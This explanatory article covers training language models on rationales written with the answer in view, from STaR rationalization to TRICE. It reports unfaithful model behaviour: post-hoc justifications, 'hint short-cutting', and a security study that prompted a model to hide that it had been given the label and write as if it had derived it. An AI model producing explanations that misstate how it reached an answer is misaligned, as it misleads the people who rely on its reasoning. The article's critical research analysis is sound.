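# Training language models on rationales written with the answer in view: derivation or post-hoc justification

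## Why models are shown the answer, and what could go wrong

Answer-conditioned rationales are step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes with the correct answer in view. To train on them, developers give the model a question and its answer, ask for the reasoning that leads from one to the other, then delete the answer from the prompt and train the model to produce that reasoning from the question alone. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced the best-known version, called rationalization. The worry is that someone who already knows an answer can often defend it without being able to find it.

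A rationale, which much of the literature calls a "chain of thought", is a text that sets out reasoning steps and ends in an answer. Language models tend to do better on hard questions when they write one before answering. The most direct way to teach a model to write good rationales is to train it on examples, but examples are scarce. Questions with answers are plentiful because an answer key is only a column of letters or numbers, while a worked solution takes time to write, often an expert's. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, still describe the shortage of written derivations as a significant bottleneck.

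Paying people to write explanations does not reliably produce good ones. Zelikman and colleagues found the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times in one crowdsourced collection of explanations for everyday questions. Automatic templates avoid such filler, but they only work where someone already knows a general method for solving the problem.

### Training on the model's own attempts

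Developers usually get around the shortage by having the model write the rationales itself. The model attempts every question in a dataset, a program compares each final answer with the key, and the developer trains the model on the attempts with correct final answers. A correctness filter is the rule that keeps a rationale only if its final answer is correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, describe this sequence of sampling, filtering and training as a standard recipe.

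The recipe relies on the assumption that rationales with right answers are, on the whole, better than rationales with wrong ones. This is reasonable, but it holds less well when a model can easily be right by luck. On a question with five choices, blind guessing succeeds about 20% of the time. One question in the *STaR* experiments asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up, given that a squirrel has just run up to its home. The model wrote that "Squirrels are not small dogs" and concluded that the answer was a tree. Because the answer is correct, the filter keeps the rationale. In mathematics, where the answer may be any number, lucky guesses are much rarer, so a correct answer is better evidence of correct work.

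A second weakness matters more here. If the model never solves a problem, the filter removes every attempt at it, so the model never trains on that problem. Zelikman and colleagues found that their model eventually stopped solving new problems because it was training only on those it could already solve.

Reinforcement learning, which is now used for much of this training, stalls in the same way. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each question. Each attempt gets a reward, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the spread of rewards within the group, and uses the result to make better attempts likelier and worse ones less likely. When every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the result is zero for every attempt. If a single attempt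 succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 0.8%.

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, isolated the effect in a simulation. Easy problems required only decisions the model already tended to get right, while hard ones included four decisions where it had no leaning towards the correct choice. After three passes through the data, GRPO had reached 99.1% accuracy on new easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. They designed the simulation to bring out this failure, so such a large contrast is expected, but real models show a similar one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, trained a small open model with three billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems graded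 by difficulty. The model trained with GRPO solved 91% of the easiest test problems and 2% of the hardest when given four tries per question.

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a commercial model from the Chinese company Baidu, also describes slow progress on hard questions where every attempt earns zero reward. Its remedy is to add part of a chain of reasoning to the question and reveal less of it as the model improves.

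### Showing the answer

A partial solution is available only if somebody has written one, but the final answer is already in the dataset for every question the model failed, and using it takes almost no effort.

Showing a model the answer also makes its task much easier. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 requires a search, but a solver who is told they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Zhou and colleagues describe the change as a shift from open-ended problem-solving to explanation. They had their model explain the correct answers and, alongside ordinary GRPO, trained it to produce those explanations from the questions alone. Its success rate on the hardest MATH problems was 23%, against 2% for GRPO without the explanations and 12% with expert-written solutions in their place. The expert solutions were correct, but the model was far less likely to produce such text itself,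 which Zhou and colleagues think made them harder to learn from.

Showing the model the answer can therefore improve accuracy, but it can also fail badly if the developer does it carelessly. In one arm of the simulation by Phan and colleagues, the full solution, including the final answer, stayed in the prompt throughout training. The model learned to exploit the answer, and its accuracy fell to chance (1%) when the solution was removed. This mistake is easy to avoid. *STaR* and *ExPO* both remove the answer from the prompt before training, so the model cannot copy it.

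However, the answer still influences the text after it is removed from the prompt, and the correctness filter gives very little protection against this. Reaching the right answer is some evidence of good reasoning when a model works from the question alone, but a model with the answer in its prompt only has to repeat it. Lee and colleagues make this point about the standard pipeline, in which the filter checks a rationale's final answer but not how the model produced the rationale.

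### Valid, plausible and faithful rationales

A driver takes the coast road and tells her passenger that she chose it because the motorway is closed. Her rationale is valid, because the motorway is closed and that supports her choice. It is also plausible, meaning that it sounds convincing. But she takes the coast road every day out of habit, and she heard about the closure on the radio only after she had turned off. Her rationale is not faithful, because it misdescribes how she made her choice. If the motorway had been open, and she had turned off because she mixed up the dates of the roadworks and thought it was closed, the same explanation would have been faithful but invalid. Her passenger would have found it equally convincing.

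Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that most later work uses. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that almost no method is perfectly faithful. Validity is separate from both properties. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Oana-Maria Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task.

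The driver's explanation is post-hoc rationalization, which means writing reasons for an answer that is already fixed instead of deriving the answer from the reasons. By that standard, a model that explains an answer it has just read in its prompt is rationalizing by design. A strictly faithful account of how it got the answer would be that the prompt contained it. This is true of every answer-conditioned rationale, good or bad, so it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to train on, but three more specific questions do.

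A reader can check line by line whether a rationale is sound, without knowing anything about the model. For example, "83 times 97 is 8,051, and both factors are prime" is sound.

The model probably wouldn't have written that line about 8,051 without the answer, since nothing in it explains why anyone would think of trying 83. The line wouldn't help with the next number either. Peng and colleagues describe the difference with two probability distributions. Training text comes from P(R | Q, A), the rationales a model writes given the question and the answer, but in use the model has to work from P(R | Q), with the question alone. They call this gap a train-inference mismatch. They worry that a model trained on such text picks up a confident, linear style with no exploration in it, and that this style fails when the answer is unknown.

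Researchers have to test a model trained on these rationales to learn whether it later uses the reasons it states, because the training data can't show this. One test is to alter the model's reasoning partway through and see whether its answer changes.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The model wrote nonsense about squirrels and small dogs and still reached the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues concede that even a model given only the question could implicitly select an answer at once and then generate a rationale to justify it, so its rationale may still be unfaithful. Zhou and colleagues report a gain in accuracy, which shows that their model learned something useful from explaining answers, but not whether the steps it now writes produce its conclusions.

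### Where the word "rationalization" comes from

In ordinary English, to rationalize something is to offer logical-sounding reasons for it, whether or not they are the right ones. Zelikman and colleagues credit *Explain Yourself!* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which uses the word in a narrower sense, with inspiring their rationalization step.

Rajani and colleagues paid crowd workers to explain the answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They then trained GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to write similar explanations in two setups. In the first, which they called reasoning, the model saw the question and the choices and wrote an explanation that a second model could use to pick an answer. In the second, called rationalization, the prompt also contained the answer, followed by the word "because".

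Reasoning explanations raised the second model's accuracy on validation questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, but the benefit disappeared on a harder version of the dataset with five choices per question instead of three. Rajani and colleagues report that rationalization improved on the previous best model by 6%, but none of their tables has a row for rationalization.

They also compared the two kinds of text, an early attempt to test whether seeing the answer changes what a model writes. It seemed to change very little. The explanations were often identical, or differed only in word order or in which answer choice they mentioned. People who read an explanation without its question could guess the answer 42% of the time for both kinds, compared with 33% by chance among three choices.

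There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The crowd workers had seen the correct answer before writing, so both versions of the model learned to imitate text written with the answer in view, and some resemblance was to be expected. The result also relied on human readers, who evidently can miss a good deal of the information that text carries about an answer. Given only the crowd workers' own explanations, people found the answer 52% of the time, while a classifier trained on such explanations found it 84.5% of the time.

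A later comparison did find a difference. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used a newer model, T5, to generate the rationales and replaced the human readers with a trained model. On the three-choice questions, the reader model chose the correct answer 62.0% of the time when T5 had generated the rationale together with its predicted answer, and 53.5% when T5 had generated it from the question alone.

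Wiegreffe and colleagues count this in favour of the rationales that came with an answer, because they study explanation, and an explanation of a decision ought to depend on the decision. Someone training a model to reason needs the answer to depend on the reasons instead. Zelikman and colleagues borrowed the word "rationalization" from the work on explanation and used it for a training example from which a model would learn how to reach answers it had not seen.

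## STaR: the original rationalization step and what it produced

STaR needs a pretrained language model, a dataset of questions with answers, and a few worked examples that include rationales. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards. Training runs in rounds, and every round has the same steps:

1. The model attempts every question. Its prompt contains the worked examples followed by the new question, so it tends to continue with a rationale and an answer in the same style.
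2. The correctness filter keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now marks the right answer, and the model writes another rationale. This is the rationalization step.
4. The filter removes any of these new rationales that still end in a wrong answer.
5. The developer deletes the mark from the questions and merges the two sets of rationales.
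6. The original pretrained model trains on the merged set. The resulting model makes the attempts in the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Zelikman and colleagues restart training from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, so one round affects the next only through the rationales its model writes.

In symbols, let *rᵢ* and *aᵢ* be the rationale and answer that the model produces from question *xᵢ* alone, and let *r′ᵢ* and *a′ᵢ* be those it produces when the prompt marks the correct answer *yᵢ*. Each round trains the original model on

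{(*xᵢ*, *rᵢ*, *yᵢ*) : *aᵢ* = *yᵢ*} ∪ {(*xᵢ*, *r′ᵢ*, *yᵢ*) : *aᵢ* ≠ *yᵢ* and *a′ᵢ* = *yᵢ*}.

Dropping everything after the ∪ gives STaR without rationalization. The examples on both sides of the ∪ contain the question without the hint, so nothing in the training data marks which rationales needed it.

One of the worked examples is a question about where people put their grapes just before checking out, with the choices mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. In the prompt for rationalization, the word "CORRECT" appears in brackets after "grocery cart". The rationale that follows is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, and that "grocery cart makes the most sense for holding grocery items". The prompt for ordinary attempts contains an identical rationale but no mark. The worked examples therefore show the model how to write a rationale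 as if it had not been given the answer.

In ordinary attempts, the model tries each question once, always choosing the most likely next word. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) attributes this design to the risk of right answers with bad rationales, which grows when a model makes many varied attempts.

### Results with and without the step

The fastest gains came in addition. The model had to add two numbers of up to five digits using a scratchpad, a fixed layout in which it works from the last pair of digits to the first and writes down the carry and the digits of the sum so far. For rationalization, the prompt also contained the correct sum, and the model had to write the scratchpad and then repeat the sum.

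Given only worked examples, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. One round of STaR with rationalization raised its accuracy on two-digit sums to 32%. Rationalization let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without it the model generally made little progress on one length until it was good at the next shorter one. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy overall, compared with 76.3% for GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads.

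The training schedule accounts for some of this speed. The first round normally lasted 40 training steps, but in the addition runs with rationalization it lasted 300. Zelikman and colleagues report that 300 steps without rationalization made the model overfit to one-digit sums, because it could solve little else. The longer first round was possible only because rationalization supplied enough varied data, but the jump to 32% still reflects the extra training as well as the content of the scratchpads.

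The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, with its five-way multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J trained on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Training questions whose rationale came from the step | 8.5% | 0.5% |

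On CommonsenseQA, rationalization brought GPT-J to within half a point of a GPT-3 model thirty times larger that was trained to answer directly. The 3.7-point difference between STaR with and without rationalization is about 45 of the 1,221 validation questions. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until its accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, so both figures are probably slightly inflated.

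The benefit of rationalization also depended on whether the training text included the worked examples. In the main results, models saw these examples both during training and when generating rationales. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of training, accuracy was 60.9% without rationalization and 69.9% with it. GPT-J reached 60.0% when trained on answers alone, so in this setting, training on the model's own successful rationales improved accuracy very little unless rationalized ones were added.

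The GSM8K result is weak evidence for or against rationalization. Adding the rationalization step raised accuracy by 0.6 points, or about eight test problems, and took ten more rounds than the 36 needed without it. Only about 37 problems in the final training set had a rationale from the step. The model solved roughly 28% of the training problems unaided and, on nearly all the others, evidently failed to reach the right answer even when the prompt contained it. So a correctness filter does remove some answer-conditioned rationales when the model is this weak. A stronger model could much more easily end its rationale with the answer it was shown.

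### Why addition leaves less room for justification

Suppose the model has to add 367 and 485 and can see that the total is 852. Its scratchpad has to record that 7 and 5 make 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1; that 6, 8 and the carry make 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1; and that 3, 4 and the carry make 8. This layout allows only one correct scratchpad, which is the same whether or not the model saw the total. Training on correct scratchpads therefore creates no train-inference mismatch, because the model practises the same procedure it will need when it isn't given the total.

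The filter also works fairly well here. Zelikman and colleagues found that a wrong scratchpad was extremely likely to lead to a wrong answer in ordinary attempts, and somewhat less likely to do so during rationalization. The difference makes sense because a model given the answer 852 can miss a carry and still write 852 at the end.

A multiple-choice question doesn't limit the rationale in this way. One can argue for almost any option in the grapes question in the style of the worked example. The argument for fruit market would be: "The answer should be a place where people have grapes before paying for them. A fruit market is a place where people have grapes before paying for them. Therefore, the answer is fruit market." This has the same form as the argument for grocery cart and sounds about as good. If the prompt had marked "fruit market" as correct, a model could have written this argument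 just as easily, and the filter would have kept it.

This weakness exists even without a hint, because lucky guesses also pass the filter. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) found that training on every rationale with a right answer did not meaningfully improve performance on logical reasoning tasks, while a tool that certified the deductions made self-improvement possible. Zelikman and colleagues concede that questions with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no decisions, cause the same problem, and they call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem.

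### What the comparison cannot separate

Adding rationalization changed several things at once, any of which could have produced the gain. The CommonsenseQA model trained on rationales for 86.7% of the training questions instead of 69.7%. The added questions were harder for the model, which had just failed them, and it wrote their rationales with the answer in view.

Zelikman and colleagues call exposure to hard problems a crucial benefit of rationalization and the larger dataset a secondary one. They also suspect that the model has less to learn from its own successful attempts, because it was already most confident about those answers. None of these explanations requires the rationalized text to be good reasoning. A model might learn from a poor rationale about a hard question simply because the text ends in the right answer.

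An experiment to test the rationales themselves would have to keep the questions fixed and change only the text. It could pair the failed questions with bare answers, or with rationales written without seeing the answer, drawn from many more attempts. Zelikman and colleagues tried something close to the second option. They dropped rationalization and had the model sample more attempts at a higher temperature, which makes its word choice more random. The resulting models were consistently worse than those trained using STaR with neither rationalization nor the extra sampling. More of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, and the scratchpads gradually became meaningless.

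That result shows that rationalization was better than random sampling from a weak model. GPT-J produced too few sound answer-blind rationales to test whether answer-conditioned ones are better. Later experiments with stronger models make that comparison.

The 8.5% share probably understates how much rationalization shaped the CommonsenseQA training data. After training on a hinted rationale, a model may write much the same rationale in the next round without the hint, which STaR then counts as unaided. The model solved 78.2% of the training questions unaided with rationalization, compared with 69.7% without it. The increase could come from better reasoning or from remembering earlier rationalizations. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* notes that STaR uses hinted rationales less often as the model memorizes correct rationales for its training questions.

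### What the rationalizations looked like

Zelikman and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen rationalizations for CommonsenseQA, which GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning. Some are good. To explain why a dog is likely to communicate with another dog by barking, the model wrote that "Dogs bark to communicate with each other". Three of the ten give no reason at all. For a question about what would easily hide a snake, the model wrote only that the answer must be something that would hide a snake, and that the answer is thick forest.

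Zelikman and colleagues observe that many of these texts follow the same pattern: the answer must have certain properties, the correct answer has them, so it is the answer. The model had got these questions wrong on its own, so they write that this "resembles template-matching more than reasoning".

The worked examples also contain the template, so the visible answer is not necessarily its source. One example, about where a man might go to find people, reads "The answer must be a place with many people" and then adds that populated areas have a lot of people. GPT-J was imitating what it had been given. Zelikman and colleagues judged its hinted rationales to be of similar quality to its unhinted ones. But GPT-J's unhinted attempts at these ten questions had ended in wrong answers, so the filter had discarded them. When the answer was marked, rationales of about the same quality passed the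 filter and entered the training set.

Zelikman and colleagues also point out a limit of the sample. They took it from the untrained model because the rationalizations left in the final round are the ones the model "struggled to learn from". They reason that if those had been good, the model would already have learned from them. This suggests that the worst rationalizations may also be the most persistent, since the model gets a hint again on each question it still answers wrongly.

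Some runs in which the model saw hints during training failed differently. Without the worked examples in later rounds, the model gradually got worse at rationalizing, and including a few hinted examples in the training data was a way to preserve this skill. But the model seems to have learned from the hinted examples that the final answer always matches the hint. In one question, Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the model must choose where he might have been. The rationale supports the airport, "a place where people can wait for flights", but ends with the train station as the answer. This matches the dataset's answer, so the rationale passes the filter.

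Zelikman and colleagues call this "hint short-cutting". It is worse than ordinary post-hoc rationalization because the rationale does not support the final answer. The standard version of STaR avoids teaching this behavior by deleting the hint before training. However, a similar mismatch between rationale and answer appears among the ten samples from the untrained model. Asked where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be, GPT-J wrote a sentence about capital cities, which was another of the choices, and then gave the marked answer, "center of town". Evidently, it could copy the hinted answer without supporting it, even though it had not been trained to do so.

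Models can also write irrelevant reasons without ever seeing a hint. A version of STaR trained without rationalization explained that figs belong in a clay pot because "Ficus are tropical plants". The example comes from a study in which twenty crowd workers each ranked three explanations for ten questions: one from GPT-J with worked examples, one from this STaR model, and one that a person had written for an earlier dataset. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation above the GPT-J one than the reverse, and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one. Readers could easily mistake these results for evidence about the rationalization step, but this model was trained without it.

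The study would be weak evidence about reasoning in any case. Raters ranked the texts by how well each justified an answer they already knew to be correct, so the rankings measure plausibility. The human explanations were also easy to beat. One justifies "cave" as a place to find fungus with the stock sentence about rivers and valleys.

### Faithfulness and bias

Zelikman and colleagues write that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that rationales reflect the model's internal processing. They warn that if a model settles on its answer first, it could choose that answer in a biased way while writing a rationale that shows no bias.

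Against this, the STaR paper points out that its method beats a model trained to answer directly, and that earlier work found that writing a rationale first improves answers. This is good evidence that the rationales affect the answers. If the model settled every answer before writing its rationale, training it to write rationales would be unlikely to raise accuracy from 60.0% to 72.5%. But average accuracy could rise even if many individual rationales played no part in the answer, and a useful rationale may still leave out the consideration that decided the answer.

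The rationalization step makes this worry more specific. A model trained on hinted examples could learn to reason towards answers, or to pick an answer early and write text that fits it.

STaR's appendix on bias also warns that the method reinforces whatever reasoning leads to the dataset's answers, including stereotypes that help predict them. In rationalization, the model receives the answer as a hint and writes an argument for it, which becomes training data. The appendix argues that this makes the problem worse because it draws out biased answers that the model might not have given by itself.

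STaR describes some early results as encouraging because the model seemed to ignore gender where it was irrelevant. Asked for a good place for a woman to store her sunglasses, the model wrote that "Sunglasses are stored in purses" and did not mention that she was a woman. By the paper's own account of faithfulness, though, this is not reassuring. A model that chose "purse" because the question was about a woman could have written the same sentence. Changing the woman to a man and checking whether the answer changed would be more informative.

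### Which later methods kept the step

Many later methods kept STaR's loop of attempting, filtering and training but left out rationalization. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known reason in *Beyond Human Data*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced ReST-EM. They trained PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming problems by sampling many solutions to each problem and keeping the correct ones. In a single sentence on related work, they report that rationalization led to a "substantial increase in false positive solutions", meaning solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

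The remark is plausible, but it is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and give no figures. The remark also doesn't separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of harder questions. Rationalization applies only to questions the model has failed, and hard questions tend to produce more bad rationales anyway. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to look for flawed rationales among those with correct answers, and found about 9% more on average when their method favoured harder questions.

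Singh and colleagues found that rationalization produced correct answers with unsound reasoning, a fault that Zelikman and colleagues had attributed to extra sampling. The strength of the models may explain the disagreement. GPT-J rarely produced sound reasoning on a hard question however often it tried, so more attempts mainly added lucky guesses. A much stronger model is more likely to find a real solution in one of its attempts, which gives the developer less reason to show it the answer.

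Several methods from 2024 took this route. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sampled 16 solutions per problem in each round, trained the model on the correct ones, and used the wrong ones to help train a second model that judges solutions. Its summary of the original STaR does not mention rationalization. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sampled 30 solutions per problem and trained the model to prefer the correct ones to the wrong ones. On GSM8K, it added the dataset's human-written solution so that every problem had at least one correct example. This solves the same problem as rationalization, but only for datasets that come with written solutions.

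*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) concedes in a footnote that sampling more does not get rid of false positives. Its method adds some protection by using a second model to score every step and rating each solution by its worst step.

Published comparisons do not show that dropping rationalization was always right. Koh and colleagues turned rationalization off for two math word-problem datasets, GSM8K and SVAMP, because it "meaningfully degrades performance", though they give no figures. They left it on for four other datasets covering science, common sense, causal reasoning and inference from text.

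Koh and colleagues ran two versions of STaR. One gave the model one attempt per question and then a hint if it failed, while the other gave it five attempts and no hints. The version with hints scored higher on all four tasks where it used them: 71.8% against 71.4% on science questions, 76.0% against 73.0% on CommonsenseQA, 64.6% against 58.8% on inference, and 94.2% against 80.0% on causal reasoning. On the word problems, where neither version used hints, the extra attempts helped slightly. Koh and colleagues did not design this comparison to test rationalization, and they used a single random seed, so the exact margins may not hold up. It is still evidence that rationalization can raise accuracy with a newer model than GPT-J.

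Hints helped on commonsense questions, even though empty justifications are easiest to write there. This may be because a commonsense rationale can teach a useful fact even when its argument is poor, whereas a word problem requires the model to choose and carry out the right calculations. A solution contrived to reach a known number teaches the wrong calculations. The addition scratchpad avoids this problem because, unlike an ordinary word problem, it has a format that fixes every step.

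Two later systems still showed the model the answer, but tried to control how the resulting text reads. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) worked with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, with no record of why anyone chose them. Lin and colleagues showed GPT-4 the state of a proof and the correct next tactic, and asked it to write the thought that would precede that tactic. They designed the prompt to prevent "hindsight-like thoughts". GPT-4 did badly at producing the right thoughts without seeing the tactic.

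A seven-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 of these thoughts solved 32.8% of a standard set of test problems, compared with 29.5% for the same model trained on tactics alone. Two rounds of ordinary attempts, with Lean checking the proofs, raised this to 34.8%. The first gain shows that answer-conditioned thoughts can help, although some of it may come from learning from GPT-4, a far stronger model. Lean checks only the tactics, and Lin and colleagues show a proof that succeeded despite a calculation error in its thought, because Lean did the calculation itself.

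In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), Khanna, Nandan and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike used a method based on AdaSTaR to train a model to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. When they showed the model the correct label, it often wrote that the answer had been provided and was therefore correct. They then used a prompt that forbade any mention of having been told the answer and instructed the model to write as if it were working out the classification from the evidence. A larger model scored each rationale from 1 to 5 on whether it read as genuine independent analysis, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 3.

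The rejected sentence was a poor lesson in security, but it accurately described where the answer came from. The new procedure selects text that hides this. It also prompts for specific evidence from the alert, which should make the rationales more useful, but a well-written post-hoc justification can cite evidence too. The correctness filter removes nothing here, because the model writes only the analysis and a program adds the correct label afterwards.

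Self-training with these rationales helped raise accuracy on validation data from 72.0% to 81.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.7%. When Khanna and colleagues skipped self-training and went straight to reinforcement learning, with a slightly different learning rate, the model reached 86.9%.

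## TRICE: which rationales would the model itself have used?

Khanna and colleagues kept the answer-conditioned rationales that read like independent analysis. A different standard is how likely the model would have been to write a rationale from the question alone. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, by Du Phan, Matthew Hoffman and colleagues at Google, expresses this standard mathematically and introduces TRICE, a training method that shows the model each answer at most once and then relies on the model's own attempts.

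### The rationale as a hidden variable

The dataset contains a question *x* and its correct answer *y*, but no rationale. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues treat the rationale *z* as a hidden variable, meaning something that influences the data but that nobody recorded. The model writes *z* with probability *p*(*z* | *x*) and then gives the answer *y* with probability *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*). Its overall chance of answering correctly is a sum over every possible rationale:

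*p*(*y* | *x*) = ∑ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*)

A good rationale should leave no doubt about the answer, so TRICE counts the closing sentence, such as "The answer is (a)", as part of *z*. The second factor is then 1 if the rationale ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. That makes *p*(*y* | *x*) the combined probability of all the rationales that end in the correct answer.

Training should raise log *p*(*y* | *x*). Its gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters for the fastest increase. For any probability *p*, calculus gives ∇ log *p* = ∇*p* / *p*, and therefore ∇*p* = *p* ∇ log *p*. Using the first rule on *p*(*y* | *x*) and the second on each *p*(*z* | *x*) gives

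∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) = ∑ [*p*(*z* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*)] ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*),

where the sum now covers only the rationales that end in *y*. The term ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*) is ordinary training on a rationale, the adjustment that makes the model likelier to write *z* when it sees *x*. The bracket is the weight that each rationale deserves. By Bayes' rule, it equals *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*), the posterior over rationales.

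So the posterior consists of the model's answer-blind rationales that reach the correct answer, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. A developer can sample from it without showing the model an answer, by collecting attempts at the question and keeping those with correct answers. Conditioning on the answer here means selecting among texts that the model wrote without seeing it.

Prompting a model with both the question and the answer does not sample rationales from the posterior, as Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) state in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*. One likely reason is that language models imitate their training text, in which people often defend an answer after stating it, whereas the posterior contains only text that came before the answer.

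### A worked example

Showing the answer saves computation. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, drawing one sample from the posterior takes a thousand attempts on average. A guide, *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*), is conditioned on the answer and can usually produce a rationale that reaches it on the first try. But the rationales it tends to produce may be quite different from those that are likely under the posterior.

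Suppose a model could respond to a question with one of four texts. The first is a sound derivation. The second reaches the right answer by a lucky shortcut. The third assumes the answer in its first line and then argues for it. The fourth is wrong.

| | Derivation | Lucky shortcut | Assumes the answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind probability, *p*(*z* \| *x*) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
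| Posterior, *p*(*z* \| *x*, *y*) | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Guide, *q*(*z* \| *x*, *y*) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Importance weight, *p*(*z* \| *x*) / *q*(*z* \| *x*, *y*) | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.0017 | none |

The three correct texts have a combined answer-blind probability of 0.101, and dividing each text's probability by this total gives its posterior probability. All of the guide's texts pass the correctness filter. If the developer trains on them in the proportions the guide produces, 60% of the training weight goes to a text that the model would write once in a thousand tries.

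To correct the difference, the developer weights each training example by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the guide. Out of 1,000 samples, the guide produces about 300 derivations, 100 shortcuts and 600 texts that assume the answer. After weighting, their proportions are 40:60:1, as in the posterior.

STaR omits these weights, so a hinted rationale counts as much as an unhinted one. Zelikman and colleagues offer a mathematical justification for STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning, but it covers only the unhinted attempts.

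The omission may do no harm on the training question itself, since all three texts end with the correct answer and training on any of them makes that answer more likely. On a new question, though, a model that has learned to start by assuming the answer isn't given one, so it must guess an answer and then justify it. A model that has learned from a derivation can try the same steps on the new question.

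A posterior sample is a rationale that the model could have written unaided, which removes the train-inference mismatch, but it need not be valid. In this example, 59% of the posterior is the lucky shortcut. The guide is better in one respect, because it produces the derivation three times as often as the shortcut. Importance weights undo this advantage along with the guide's bias toward texts that assume the answer. A developer who could detect and delete those texts would do better to leave the rest unweighted, since 75% of what remained would be derivations.

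Lucky rationales appear in TRICE's own output. In one word problem, Samantha's last name has three fewer letters than Bobbie's, and Bobbie's would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's if it lost two letters. Grey has four letters, so Bobbie's name has ten and Samantha's has seven. The model counted five letters for Jamie, doubled that to ten, and did not add back the two letters. The two mistakes cancelled out, and it answered seven. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues found fewer such cases in word problems than in multiple-choice tasks. They report that these cases did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks, but they did not formally assess the quality of the reasoning.

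### How TRICE samples from the posterior

TRICE keeps a memory with one rationale for each training question. A guide may fill the memory at the start. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes a new rationale for each question in a small batch, without seeing the answer.
2. If the new rationale ends correctly, it replaces the one in memory. Otherwise the old one stays.
3. The model trains on the rationales now in memory for that batch, skipping any question for which it has no correct one yet.

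This is a simple case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from distributions that are hard to sample from directly. The general rule accepts a proposal *z̃* in place of the current *z* with probability min{1, *p*(*y* | *x*, *z̃*) / *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)}. Both probabilities in the ratio are 0 or 1 here, so the rule reduces to accepting every correct proposal. If the model stayed fixed, the memory would converge on the posterior whatever it contained at first. The model changes during training, so TRICE has to keep refreshing the memory.

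The model needs 1 / *p*(*y* | *x*) attempts on average to replace a rationale, or about ten in the worked example. Hard questions therefore keep their first rationale longest, and if a guide wrote it, the model trains on answer-conditioned text without weights until it finds a replacement. On most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks described below, TRICE visited each question roughly 107 times. If the model's chance of solving a question stayed at 1%, the guide's rationale would still be there after all those visits about a third of the time. So TRICE limits the guide's influence but doesn't remove it, and the remaining influence is concentrated on the questions the model finds hardest.

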